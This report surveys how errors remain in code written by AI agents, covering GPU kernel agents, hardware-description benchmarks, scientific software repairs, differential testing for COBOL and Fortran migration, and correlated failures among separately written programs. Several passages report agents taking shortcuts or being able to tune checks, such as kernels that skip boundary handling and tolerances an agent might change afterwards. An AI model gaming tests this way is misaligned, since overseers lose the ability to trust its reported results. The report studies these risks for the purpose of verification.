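When the aim is a correct kernel, $z$ is 1 for success and $-0.2$ for failure. Notes with more credit rank higher in later searches. SAGE can condense a note into a short rule that stays in the prompt once the agent has used the note at least three times, on at least three operators, and its average credit is positive.

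For example, one kernel crashed while picking elements out of an array. The agent used two of the five notes the search returned. One recorded that the host processor can't read an address in the accelerator's memory, and the other gave a way to read the value on the accelerator instead.

Fan and colleagues compared four versions of the agent on 88 operators, with three models. Every version could revise each kernel up to 30 times, using results from the compiler and the chip. The table gives the percentage of operators for which the agent found a kernel that compiled, then the percentage for which it found a correct one:

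| Notes available to the agent | Qwen3-Coder-Next | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None from other tasks | 35.2 / 1.1 | 55.7 / 18.2 | 79.5 / 42.0 |
| A fixed collection | 51.1 / 21.6 | 73.9 / 37.5 | 88.6 / 59.1 |
| A growing collection, equal credit | 65.9 / 26.1 | 89.8 / 56.8 | 97.7 / 84.1 |
| SAGE | 75.0 / 31.8 | 95.5 / 64.8 | 98.9 / 95.5 |

Without notes from other tasks, GLM-5.2 never produced a correct kernel for 33 of the 70 operators for which it had produced one that compiled. With SAGE, the number fell to 3 out of 87. For the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, it rose from 30 to 38, because the notes helped the model write kernels that compiled more than they helped it write correct ones. Training a model on Gleam had a similar effect.

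The agent had up to 30 rounds to revise a kernel until it passed the correctness test, so these scores overstate how often its first attempt was right. On a set of 16 more complex operators from another library, SAGE solved 11 with GLM-5.2 and 13 with the newer GLM-5.3.

Errors can become harder to see as an agent repairs its code, as happened when SAGE took 23 attempts to get a first correct version of one attention kernel. The agent fixed the compiler errors early on. Mismatched signals between parts of the chip then made the kernel hang. Once the agent fixed those, the kernel finished but gave wrong numbers, partly because the agent had left out the part of the calculation that tracks word positions. The agent could tell that the numbers were wrong only because it had a correct implementation to compare them with.

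### What retrieved documentation adds

An agent's own notes can't contain a technique it has never tried. Chen and colleagues' system, AscendEvolve (October 2026), therefore searches a library of 236 sources, including Huawei's programming guides, existing kernels and files from the target machine. The agent asks one specific question at a time, such as whether a function accepts a certain type of number. The system checks each answer against the installed software version, because a nearly identical passage for another version produces "code that looks right and does not compile". AscendEvolve develops several designs for each kernel, then tries to combine their strengths.

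With GPT-5.5, AscendEvolve produced kernels that compiled for 52 of 53 operators, and 69% of test cases gave correct results. On the eight hardest operators, seven kernels compiled but only 35% of cases were correct. As with MultiLangBench, the 69% and 35% are shares of tests passed, not of fully correct programs.

The evidence that the documentation made kernels correct more often is mixed. On the 21 operators of the second-hardest level, removing the library cut the share of kernels that compiled from 100% to 62%, and the share of correct cases from 60% to 40%. But Reflexion, a simpler method in which the same model revises a kernel in response to test results, got 61% of those cases right without the library. It also matched AscendEvolve's 69% over all 53 operators, though it did worse on the hardest operators (4% against 35%) and better on a group of easier ones (99% against 86%). Documentation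 seems most useful when a model would otherwise find no workable design.

Even accurate documentation can lead to a wrong result. When AscendEvolve prepared to write AdamW, a common method for training neural networks, it found that a closely related Huawei kernel put a small stabilising constant in a different place from the reference implementation. Copying Huawei's arithmetic would have produced a kernel that compiled and ran but gave slightly different numbers from the reference. The system divided up the data as Huawei's kernel did and took the formula from the reference.

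### Circuits in VHDL and Verilog

Engineers describe digital circuits mainly in Verilog or VHDL. Verilog is concise and looks like C, while VHDL is wordier and stricter and remains common in aerospace and other safety-critical work. The evidence is mixed on whether models do worse in VHDL, even though most AI benchmarks for hardware code use Verilog.

In *VHDLSuite*, Shen, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate 206 Verilog problems and their tests into VHDL. They kept only problems whose translated design passed its tests in simulation. Seven models then answered each problem five times, without tools. The researchers also tested three of the models on the original Verilog problems. GPT 5.1 Codex Max did notably better in Verilog, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM 4.6V did better in VHDL.

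The translation makes it hard to attribute these differences to the languages. Translated descriptions tended to spell out details such as internal signal names and the number of states, which may have made the VHDL version easier. Other descriptions lost information in translation. Shen and colleagues inspected the eight problems that no model solved and found that the translation had replaced diagrams with inadequate prose or introduced errors.

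The Verilog results, in per cent, separate answers that failed to compile from answers that compiled and failed in simulation. The last column is $e$:

| Problems | Model | Correct | Compiled but wrong | Did not compile | Wrong after compiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short exercises | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 17 |
| Short exercises | GPT 5.1 Codex Max | 87.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 9 |
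| Short exercises | GLM 4.6V | 68.6 | 13.3 | 18.1 | 16 |
| Complete modules | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2 | 18.4 | 28.4 | 26 |
| Complete modules | GPT 5.1 Codex Max | 55.2 | 17.2 | 27.6 | 24 |
| Complete modules | GLM 4.6V | 40.4 | 11.2 | 48.4 | 22 |

On complete modules, the weakest model has the lowest $e$ because the compiler rejected nearly half of its answers. All three models date from late 2025. A current agent that could compile its own code would probably remove most of the failures in the second-last column, but the wrong circuits that compile would need some other check.

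VHDL is so strict that some failures are only errors of form. One model wrote a 16-bit adder with correct logic but put the top-level circuit before the components it uses. VHDL requires the components first, so the compiler reported six errors, and the model fixed them all by changing the order. The most widespread error in VHDL was a signal with no proper starting value. Compilers normally accept this, so finding it requires a simulation. The simulation's test program can also be wrong, as it was for one counter whose design had been correct from the start.

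Real designs spread their definitions over many files. *VHDL-REPOBENCH* (Vijayaraghavan, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100 public VHDL projects and asked models to write missing parts. GPT-4o, the best model tested, passed 41.3% of about 1,200 tasks that called for one module and 19.8% of 20 tasks that called for a complete project. A pass usually meant only that the code compiled, since just 135 of the single-module tasks had tests of what the circuit did. The share of modules GPT-4o got right was therefore probably lower than 41.3%. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

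### Three kinds of error in scientific code

Scientific programs can be wrong in ways that call for different checks.

An interface error is a call that doesn't match the installed library. A model may call a function that never existed, or one that a later version removed. In a compiled language such as Fortran or C++, the build normally fails with an error that names the missing function. In Python, the error usually doesn't appear until the program reaches the faulty line, which may be in a branch that rarely runs. Neither a compiler nor Python will report an error if the function still exists but one of its default settings has changed.

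A numerical error is a fault in how the program solves its equations. The time step may be too long, the grid too coarse, or a coefficient in an integration formula wrong. The program still compiles, and its output is often a smooth, plausible curve. To find the fault, someone can test the program on a problem with an exact solution, or refine the grid and check whether the answer converges as theory predicts. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that solve partial differential equations, therefore requires code to run and to stay within limits on error and running time.

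A program with a scientific error solves the wrong problem, perhaps very accurately. It may use the wrong unit, sign or definition, or a formula outside the range where it holds. Refining the grid doesn't help, because the program still converges to the wrong answer. A compiler detects many interface errors, few numerical errors and almost no scientific ones.

### How often models get the numerical work wrong

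In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) tested 15 models on finite element analysis. Engineers use this method to work out how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces and solving equations that link them. Each of the 17 tasks described the physics, formulas and required output in detail. Because the models didn't have to decide what to compute, the results mainly concern numerical and implementation errors.

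Without running any code, the models got between 32.9% and 87.1% of attempts right. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% each. Results varied widely between tasks. Fourteen of the 15 models got one mesh-generation task right on all five attempts. On another task, which asked for the formulas that describe bending within one triangular piece of a plate, only 4 of 75 attempts succeeded.

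The researchers then gave six of the models tools to run and revise their code. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest without tools, went from 32.9% to 65.9% in a simple setup called SimpleAgent. To measure consistency, Hamdi and colleagues gave each model five attempts per task. If $c$ of the five succeed, the chances that three attempts drawn from them include at least one success, and that all three succeed, are

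$$\text{Pass@3} = 1-\frac{\binom{5-c}{3}}{\binom{5}{3}}, \qquad \text{Pass}^3 = \frac{\binom{c}{3}}{\binom{5}{3}}.$$

A model that succeeds three times out of five has a Pass@3 of 100% and a Pass³ of 10%. Claude Opus 5, using SimpleAgent, averaged 96.5% on Pass@3 and 77.1% on Pass³. Pass@3 is the relevant figure for a team that can recognise the correct attempt. A team that can't and takes whatever the agent submits needs something closer to Pass³. The 19.4-point gap is the chance that three attempts include both right and wrong ones, in which case comparing their outputs would at least reveal a problem. There is a 3.5% chance that all three are wrong.

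SimpleAgent accepts a submission only if the agent's latest test run ended without an error. Across the six models, 9 of 510 runs hit a time or budget limit. The other 501 produced submissions, and 146 of these (29%) were wrong, even though the tasks had unusually complete instructions. In a second setup, OpenHands, 103 of 425 submissions (24%) were wrong.

Hamdi and colleagues used language models to classify what had gone wrong with the agents' own checks in these 249 cases. In 73.1% the tests didn't cover enough conditions, and in 28.5% they contained the same error as the code. A version with separate coding and testing agents reached a Pass³ of 88.8%, which suggests that independent testing helps. But that version used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers hadn't tried in the ordinary SimpleAgent setup, so some of the gain may come from stronger models.

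Scientists also ask models to make existing programs faster. Cui, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *HPC-Bench*, took 114 workloads from high-performance computing and had three models from the second half of 2025 rewrite the part of each that used the most time. The models had no tools. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts was correct and fast enough:

| Kind of code | Correct and no slower | Correct and at least 1.5 times as fast |
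|---|---|---|
| One processor core | 67–72% | 10–17% |
| Parallel code on 16 threads | 27–36% | 15–25% |
| GPU code in CUDA | 45–54% | 9–11% |

These figures can't be used to estimate $e$, because a correct but slower rewrite counts as a failure, and splitting a small job across 16 threads can easily slow it down. They do suggest caution about accepting a rewrite for its speed, because the typical speed gain was small and every rewrite could introduce an error. The figures also may not apply to Fortran. OpenAI's MultiLangBench includes Fortran, but its task is to build a database engine, which has little in common with a physics simulation.

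### Wrong science in code that runs

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on scientific errors. It tested eight coding agents on 119 tasks from 98 research software projects, in fields from chemistry to astronomy. Many of the tasks were to repair faults that people had made, including some in programs that can still run and print a result. For example, one program converted a grid to another unit without converting the density threshold that went with it. Another, for magnetic resonance data, gave a frequency drift a sign inconsistent with the rest of the calculation. A genomics program stopped reading its database when a different file ended, so a statistical test used too low a count.

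Each agent could see some tests while it worked. Hidden tests then applied the same scientific principle to other cases, such as different scales, boundary conditions or input orderings. Claude Opus 5, which did best, averaged 96.6% on the visible tests but passed every hidden test on only 47.9% of the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed every visible test on every task, yet 69 of its 119 repairs (58%) failed at least one hidden test. Because all of its repairs passed the visible tests, those tests could not help anyone decide which repairs to accept.

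Very few of the failures were crashes. Across the eight agents there were 643 unsuccessful attempts, and Xu and colleagues classed only 4 as failing to complete the run or its evaluation. They sorted the other 639 by cause:

| Cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Repair incomplete, or inconsistent with the rest of the program | 211 |
| Wrong scientific concept or definition | 177 |
| Right for the visible case, but not for others under the same principle | 153 |
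| Symptom treated without finding the cause | 98 |

The second and third rows, which are the most directly scientific, make up just over half. The largest cause is an ordinary software problem in which the agent corrects a formula in one module but leaves another module relying on the old one. A reviewer who knows the science but not the program could miss this, which matters for a large simulator whose developers have left.

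Giving the agent more scientific background didn't reliably help. Xu and colleagues compared results on 91 tasks with and without material such as equations, extracts from papers and expert advice. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 tasks with the material and 33 without it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 21 with it and 15 without. Neither difference is strong evidence that the material had an effect. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 8 tasks only with the material and 12 only without it, and if the material made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. DeepSeek solved 9 tasks only with the material and 3 only without it, a split that would occur about 15% of the time on the same assumption. After reading GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, the researchers thought the background sometimes supplied a constraint missing from the code and sometimes led the agent to stick with the wrong explanation.

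### How much error is left after the code compiles

The results below come from different models, on tasks of different difficulty, so they don't rank the fields. They do show that code can get past the compiler, and sometimes past tests, with very different amounts of error left in it:

| Code | What it had already passed | Still wrong | Who or what could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend kernels, GLM-5.2 without stored notes | Compiler | 47% | An existing version of the same operator |
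| Ascend kernels, GLM-5.2 with SAGE | Compiler | 3% | An existing version of the same operator |
| Verilog modules, three models | Compiler | 22–26% | Simulation, with tests by someone who knows what the circuit should do |
| Finite element code, six models with SimpleAgent | The agent's last test run | 29% | An engineer with a known solution |
| Repairs to research software, DeepSeek V4 Pro | All visible tests | 58% | A specialist in that field who also knows the program |

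Kernels can have a high error rate and still be fairly easy to check. Most of those in these studies duplicate an existing operator, so a person who can't read AscendC can run both and compare the numbers. This still requires good test inputs and rules against shortcuts. Fan and colleagues, for example, had to forbid kernels from leaving out boundary handling. Even for a new operator, someone who understands the mathematics can often write a slow, simple version in a familiar language to compare against. Wen and colleagues did this in PyTorch, a standard Python library, for two operators from a newly published type of neural network. AscendC experts are then needed more to make the kernel fast than to find wrong answers.

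A circuit may have no earlier version to compare it with. Anyone who can run a simulator can see what the design does at each clock tick, but someone has to know what it should have done. That takes knowledge of the product more than of VHDL, so a company can still have it after losing its VHDL engineers.

An engineer can detect many numerical errors by running the code on a problem with a known answer, although few researchers in O'Brien and colleagues' survey mentioned this check. Scientific errors are harder to find because the output may look reasonable to everyone except a few specialists. A magnetic resonance researcher might notice that a drift has the wrong sign, but a good Python programmer would have no reason to. At a laboratory where nobody who wrote the simulator remains, perhaps nobody would notice, and the old program may be the only record of the intended answer.

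## Comparing the code with a program already trusted

An old program can supply the expected results for testing its AI-written replacement, even if nobody remembers why it works as it does. In differential testing, a team runs both programs on the same inputs and examines every disagreement. McKeeman described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) after using it for several years on C compilers. It uses computer time to save people the work of predicting each result. McKeeman thought it should be especially useful when a new program has to behave exactly like the one it replaces.

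Differential testing had its best-known success with C compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs with a tool named Csmith and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently turned others into wrong code. They didn't need to know what a random program should do, because if two compilers made it behave differently, at least one was suspect.

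### The steps

Suppose a bank has an agent rewrite its COBOL interest program in Java. The old program is the obvious reference, but the bank can't run thousands of experiments on the live system. It usually has to compile a copy on another machine and replace the databases and connected programs with stand-ins that return prepared answers. The comparison shows whether the Java matches the copy, which may behave slightly differently from the original if, for example, the two machines encode text differently.

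Next, the team generates inputs. McKeeman ranked test inputs for a C compiler on seven levels, from random characters up to programs modelled on real code. Random characters rarely got past the part of the compiler that recognises words, so they tested little else. They would also test little of a COBOL program that rejects malformed account records. Inputs also include the program's settings. The first time McKeeman generated random command-line options, one compiler failed to compile its own header files.

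Both programs then run on every input, and a script compares the results. Comparing only the final outputs can miss a fault, because one mistake may cancel another, or the program may overwrite a wrong value before it finishes. Comparing intermediate values too catches more of these faults and shows where the two programs first diverge.

When the script reports a disagreement, the team reduces the input to a small case that still produces it. If one total differs after both programs have processed 10,000 accounts, a script can delete half the accounts, check whether the difference remains, and repeat until perhaps one account is left. Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, found that the existing technique of removing pieces of text typically left C programs that were too large or no longer valid. Bank records pose a similar problem if deleting accounts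 leaves a header with the wrong count, so the reducing script has to be written for that format.

Finally, someone decides which program is wrong, if either is. The C standard, for example, doesn't define what happens when a program shifts a number by too many places, so McKeeman added checks and reran each test program that had caused a disagreement, discarding those that did anything the standard leaves undefined. In a migration, the old behaviour is normally treated as correct, even if it looks odd, but the fault may also be in the stand-ins.

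### A simulator with no tests

Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, from September 2026, describes how the French AI company moved 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The code, a reservoir simulator that models fluids in underground rock, had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

Fortran 77 programs keep much of their data in shared memory that any routine can change. In C++, a routine can receive its inputs explicitly and return a result, so a good translation has a different structure. For example, when Mistral translated a routine that computed gas density, the loop over the grid moved into the code that called the routine. A reviewer could no longer check the two versions line by line and had to compare their numerical results instead.

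Mistral therefore built what it called a parity harness before migrating anything. The team added routines that exported the Fortran program's state at chosen points, and a C++ test framework that loaded these snapshots. In one example, the Fortran program saved a gas density of 42.71834, and the C++ module had to reproduce it. The client's reservoir engineers picked the critical intermediate points. This saved the scarce experts' time, because they only had to decide which quantities mattered, and the Fortran program supplied the expected values.

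Mistral tried three ways of organising the work. It first gave each Fortran routine to its own agent and let the agents work unsupervised for a week. The resulting code worked, but it kept the original's shared memory and tangled jumps, and looked like "Fortran retyped in C++ syntax". Mistral then had planner, coder, tester and code reviewer agents work together on each module. The code was much better, but when the agents met a difficult bug, they tried a few fixes and stalled, with nobody available to help. In the arrangement Mistral kept, a person runs coder, tester and reviewer agents on one module at a time and steps in when they get stuck.

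The harness could not have revealed that the unsupervised agents' code was badly structured, because such code can still produce exactly the right numbers. A team that wants maintainable code needs to review its structure separately, which takes someone who knows C++ but not necessarily reservoirs. Mistral sells the agents it used, so its account supports the claim that such a harness is practical more strongly than the claim that the finished code has few faults.

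### What a run of passing tests shows

Suppose a team draws test inputs at random, and the two programs disagree on a share $q$ of all such inputs. The chance that $n$ tests show no disagreement is $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ were large, a clean run would be very unlikely. The values of $q$ that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfy

$$(1-q)^n \ge 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \le 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

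After 3,000 tests without a disagreement, the team can say with 95% confidence that the programs disagree on less than about 0.1% of inputs. The true rate may be zero, but if the bank processes a million accounts a night, nearly 1,000 of them could still be wrong every night.

Rare branches are the main way that faults escape. Suppose the Java mishandles a special rule that applies to one account in 100,000. The chance that 3,000 random accounts include even one of these is

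$$1-(1-0.00001)^{3000} \approx 3\%.$$

The tests would miss the fault 97% of the time, yet the nightly run would trigger it about ten times. The team would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of reaching the rule at least once. If the rule applied to only one ten-digit account number and the team generated numbers at random, no practical number of tests would be enough.

The $3/n$ bound also holds only for inputs like those tested. Tests on accounts sampled from March don't check a calculation that runs only at the end of the year. If an agent has revised the code until it passes those same 3,000 tests, the bound no longer holds and the team needs 3,000 new ones.

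For software on which lives depend, the number of test runs needed becomes impractical. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs.

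### Searching for rare branches

At American Express, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues built the Locksmith Loop, a system that searches for inputs to reach rare branches (*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, 2026). A conventional translator turns the COBOL into Java, but an AI agent repairs the translator when the two programs behave differently, so the agent's mistakes can still end up in the Java.

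Each test sets the program's starting values and the prepared answers that its stand-ins return. Six search methods look for tests that reach new branches. One covers every pair of choices at least once, another picks inputs unlike those already tried, and another learns which values tend to reach new branches. The search stops when two consecutive rounds find nothing new. The numbers of branches reached by the six methods differed by only two or three, which suggests that the program and its test set-up limited the search more than the choice of method did.

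COBOL programmers call a named block of code a paragraph. The researchers call a paragraph locked if the search can't reach it. It might run only after a database has returned an exact sequence of results. To unlock it, the agent makes the same change to the COBOL and the Java, such as forcing one of those results or calling the paragraph directly. The system keeps the change only if it reaches new branches and both programs still enter the same paragraphs, make the same external requests in the same order and finish with the same values. The search then resumes from the newly unlocked code.

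| Program | Lines of COBOL | Paragraphs reached | Branches reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-source program | 430 | 16 of 16 | 60 of 62 (97%) |
| Medium open-source program | 924 | 24 of 25 | 108 of 146 (74%) |
| Production-like program | 4,114 | 135 of 142 | 397 of 432 (92%) |

On the largest program, searching alone reached 110 paragraphs, and adding the forced changes reached another 25. The Java matched the COBOL on all 166 tests, partly because the agent kept making repairs until the programs agreed. The $3/n$ bound doesn't apply to this result because the system chose the tests for the branches they reached. Forcing a paragraph to run tests the code inside it but not the condition that normally guards it, so the altered programs can agree even if the Java has that condition wrong.

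### Faults planted on purpose

In *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (October 2026), Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues reported on a program of 33,429 lines. This time the system worked backwards from a target branch, looking for starting values and prepared answers that would lead there. A test counted only if it reached the branch from the program's normal starting point and behaved the same way when repeated. The final 849 tests reached 78.1% of branches and 95.7% of paragraphs, and took about 12 minutes to run on both programs. The comparison led to 61 lasting repairs to the Java and 8 to the test equipment.

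When the Java agreed with the COBOL on all 849 tests, the researchers planted 450 faults in it, one at a time. The tests detected 214 of them (47.6%). This table covers the 379 planted faults that were in code the tests reached:

| Planted fault | Detected | Reached by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a write to a file | 43 | 43 |
| Deleted a call to a paragraph | 40 | 40 |
| Reversed a condition | 39 | 42 |
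| Deleted an assignment | 26 | 38 |
| Changed a comparison operator | 22 | 43 |
| Misplaced a field in shared memory | 6 | 19 |
| Read the neighbouring entry in a table | 11 | 37 |
| Swapped AND and OR | 13 | 45 |
| Changed the sign handling of a decimal number | 6 | 37 |
| Changed precision or rounding | 0 | 35 |

The last row matters most for a bank. *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (Smith, 2026) lists arithmetic precision among the things a migration must preserve. But tests can run an interest calculation many times without revealing how it rounds. Interest of 5% on 1,000.00 is exactly 50.00 under any rounding rule. On 1,234.56 it is 61.728, which becomes 61.73 if the program rounds and 61.72 if it drops the last digit. The researchers blame tests that rarely used values near such boundaries. Of the 32 undetected faults of various kinds that they examined, 26 would have shown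 up only with an input missing from every test that reached the faulty code. The other 6 did not change what the program did.

If a model gets 90% of its programs right, about 1.1% of the programs that pass testing will be faulty when the tests detect 90% of incorrect programs, and about 5.5% when they detect 47.6%. These estimates are rough because an agent's real mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than planted ones, but they show that high coverage can be weak evidence that code is correct. The 849 tests also included only runs that ended successfully, so they don't check how the Java code handles errors.

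Planting faults is becoming part of ordinary tools. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that compares the old and new programs on identical inputs and plants defects to see whether the tests detect them. Its verdicts include "PROVEN" and "PARTLY PROVEN", but these are based on test runs, so even "PROVEN" is a much weaker guarantee than formal verification provides.

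### How close is close enough

A bank can require two programs to agree to the cent, but scientific programs usually can't agree exactly. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1. A GPU often adds numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, so even a correct translation may not match the original exactly.

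Testers therefore set a tolerance. A common rule accepts a new result $x$ against a reference result $y$ if

$$|x-y| \le a + r|y|,$$

where $r$ limits the relative difference and $a$ is a small allowance for results near zero. If the tolerance is too tight, experts waste time on harmless differences. If it is too loose, wrong code passes, as some faulty GPU kernels do.

In *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting*, Hanawa (2026) used an AI agent to move parts of a Fortran weather simulator to GPUs. The agent saved the program's state during a simulation of a real typhoon, then compared each new kernel's output with the saved values, element by element. Five of the 162 kernels showed discrepancies caused by differences in floating-point arithmetic or built-in mathematical functions. Some involved subtracting nearly equal numbers, which leaves a result that is largely rounding error.

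Others involved thresholds. Suppose a simulator treats precipitation as snow below 0 °C and as rain above it. A difference in the last decimal place of the temperature can make one version compute snow and the other rain, and their results will then be far apart. Widening the tolerance enough to accept this would also hide serious faults. Someone who knows the physics has to decide whether both answers are acceptable. After Hanawa's comparison, the simulator's developers had five kernels to look at instead of 162.

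A team without such an expert can estimate a reasonable tolerance by running the old program with a different compiler or number of processors and measuring how much the results change. The team should do this before it sees the new program's output, and the agent should not be able to change the tolerance afterwards.

### Bugs in the reference

Agreement with an old program is evidence of what Ferenczi and colleagues call "the truth of compatibility, not the truth of semantics". If a COBOL program charges the wrong interest in leap years, a Java translation passes the comparison only if it reproduces the error.

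In a direct migration, they consider it desirable to keep the old program's behaviour, including its bugs. Any change would look like a new fault to the people who maintain the Java, and everyone may have come to expect the old behaviour. They advise matching the old program first and improving the new one later. This order also makes checking easier. If an agent corrects bugs while translating, every correction appears as a disagreement between the two programs, and someone has to separate the corrections from the agent's mistakes. It is simpler to have the agent list suspected bugs and leave them in place until the comparison is finished.

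An inherited bug is a greater risk for a laboratory, because it relies on the simulator to find out what is true. If the old program has the wrong sign in one equation, a faithful translation will have it too, and comparing the two will not reveal the error. Only a reference independent of the old program could reveal it.

### Programs that share mistakes

One candidate is a second program that someone else wrote from the same requirements. It won't contain the first program's bugs unless its author made the same mistakes. Engineers have long relied on this idea in N-version programming, which runs several separately written versions side by side and takes the majority answer.

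In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

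If version $i$ fails on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and the failures are independent, then the expected number of tests out of $T$ on which at least two versions fail is

$$T\left(1-\prod_i(1-p_i)-\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\ne i}(1-p_j)\right).$$

The formula subtracts from 1 the chance that no version fails and the chance that exactly one does, which leaves the chance that at least two fail on the same test. For these programs it gives 127 such tests, but the actual number was 1,255, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On some tests, eight of the 27 programs failed together. Yet 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, so the work was not careless. Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and their students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been most difficult.

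Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Later experiments also found correlated failures, though to varying degrees.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They had 23 models, running in five agent tools, each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million further inputs. Among the other 21, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

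Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that encloses the triangle. Changing the programming language did little to prevent shared failures. There were 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

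Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures in a million tests, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Programs written by better models also have fewer mistakes to share, and none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex tool failed at all.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of problem but mostly weaker models. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, and the study discarded programs that failed basic tests. If two of the remaining programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they should share $F_iF_j/T$ failures on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more than that, and about 72% did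 on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. This is partly because some tests are harder for every model, but that doesn't make the shared failures easier to detect.

On average, 88% of single programs passed every test, and majority votes among five programs did so 91% of the time. This improvement was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Using different models reduced shared failures more than changing the language did, and changing the wording of the prompt had almost no effect.

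These results change what a clean comparison means. Two programs with the same circle mistake could agree on all million inputs. The $3/n$ rule would then put their rate of disagreement below 3 in a million, although both were wrong on hundreds of those inputs. More generally, let $p$ be the new program's failure rate, and let $s$ be the share of its failures on which the second program gives the same wrong answer. The programs disagree on at least a share $(1-s)p$ of inputs, so after $n$ random tests without a disagreement,

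$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-s)}.$$

With 3,000 tests, the limit on the failure rate is 0.1% if $s=0$ and 1% if $s=0.9$. If $s=1$, the tests put no limit on the failure rate. Nobody can measure $s$ without knowing the right answers. A team can try to lower $s$ by using different models, but it has no sound basis for assuming that $s$ is zero.

### When independent programs disagree too much

Separately written scientific programs also have the opposite problem. In the early 1990s, Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared about 15 large, independently developed commercial packages that process seismic data, the echoes that reveal rock layers underground (Never Work in Theory, *How Reliable is Scientific Software*, 2021). The packages implemented the same algorithms and processed the same input data (Hatton, *The T-Experiments*, 1997).

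Hatton and Roberts reported in *How accurate is scientific software* that the disagreement between packages grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. At that rate, two separately written programs the size of the code Mistral migrated would differ by about 10%, though nobody knows whether the trend holds for reservoir simulators. The differences between the packages were also not random, so averaging the results of several packages would not reliably remove the error.

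A laboratory that compares an AI-written simulator with another group's program might find a 5% difference and be unable to tell which is wrong. The comparison can still expose gross errors, such as a result that is ten times too large. For finding smaller errors, the laboratory's own old program is a more useful reference, even with its inherited bugs, because it is at least possible for the new code to match it closely.

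### When there is no reference

If no trusted program exists, a team can have several models write the program separately and ask an expert about each disagreement. The expert's limited time then goes to specific inputs on which at least one program is probably wrong. The expert doesn't need to read any code and only has to work out the right answer for a small, reduced case.

The programs should come from different models, and the expert should settle unclear points in the requirements before any model starts. In the missile experiment, programs could measure an angle in two ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic, and the requirements did not specify which to use. With the prescribed tolerance, the two ways produced different decisions in borderline cases. One sentence in the requirements specifying the method would have prevented those disagreements.

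Agreement among the programs is much weaker evidence than a match with a trusted program. The team can accept the result for work where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. For more serious work, the expert should check some cases by hand, starting with boundary values, where models are most likely to make the same mistake.

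## Making tests that wrong code cannot pass

A test can pass wrong code even when it compares that code with a correct program. The best evidence comes from GPU kernels, which nearly always have a correct reference. When a wrong kernel passes, the usual cause is the test inputs or the tolerance. Kernels are also scarce in training data. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) compares a public collection of 18,162 kernel examples with a Python collection of 96 million samples.

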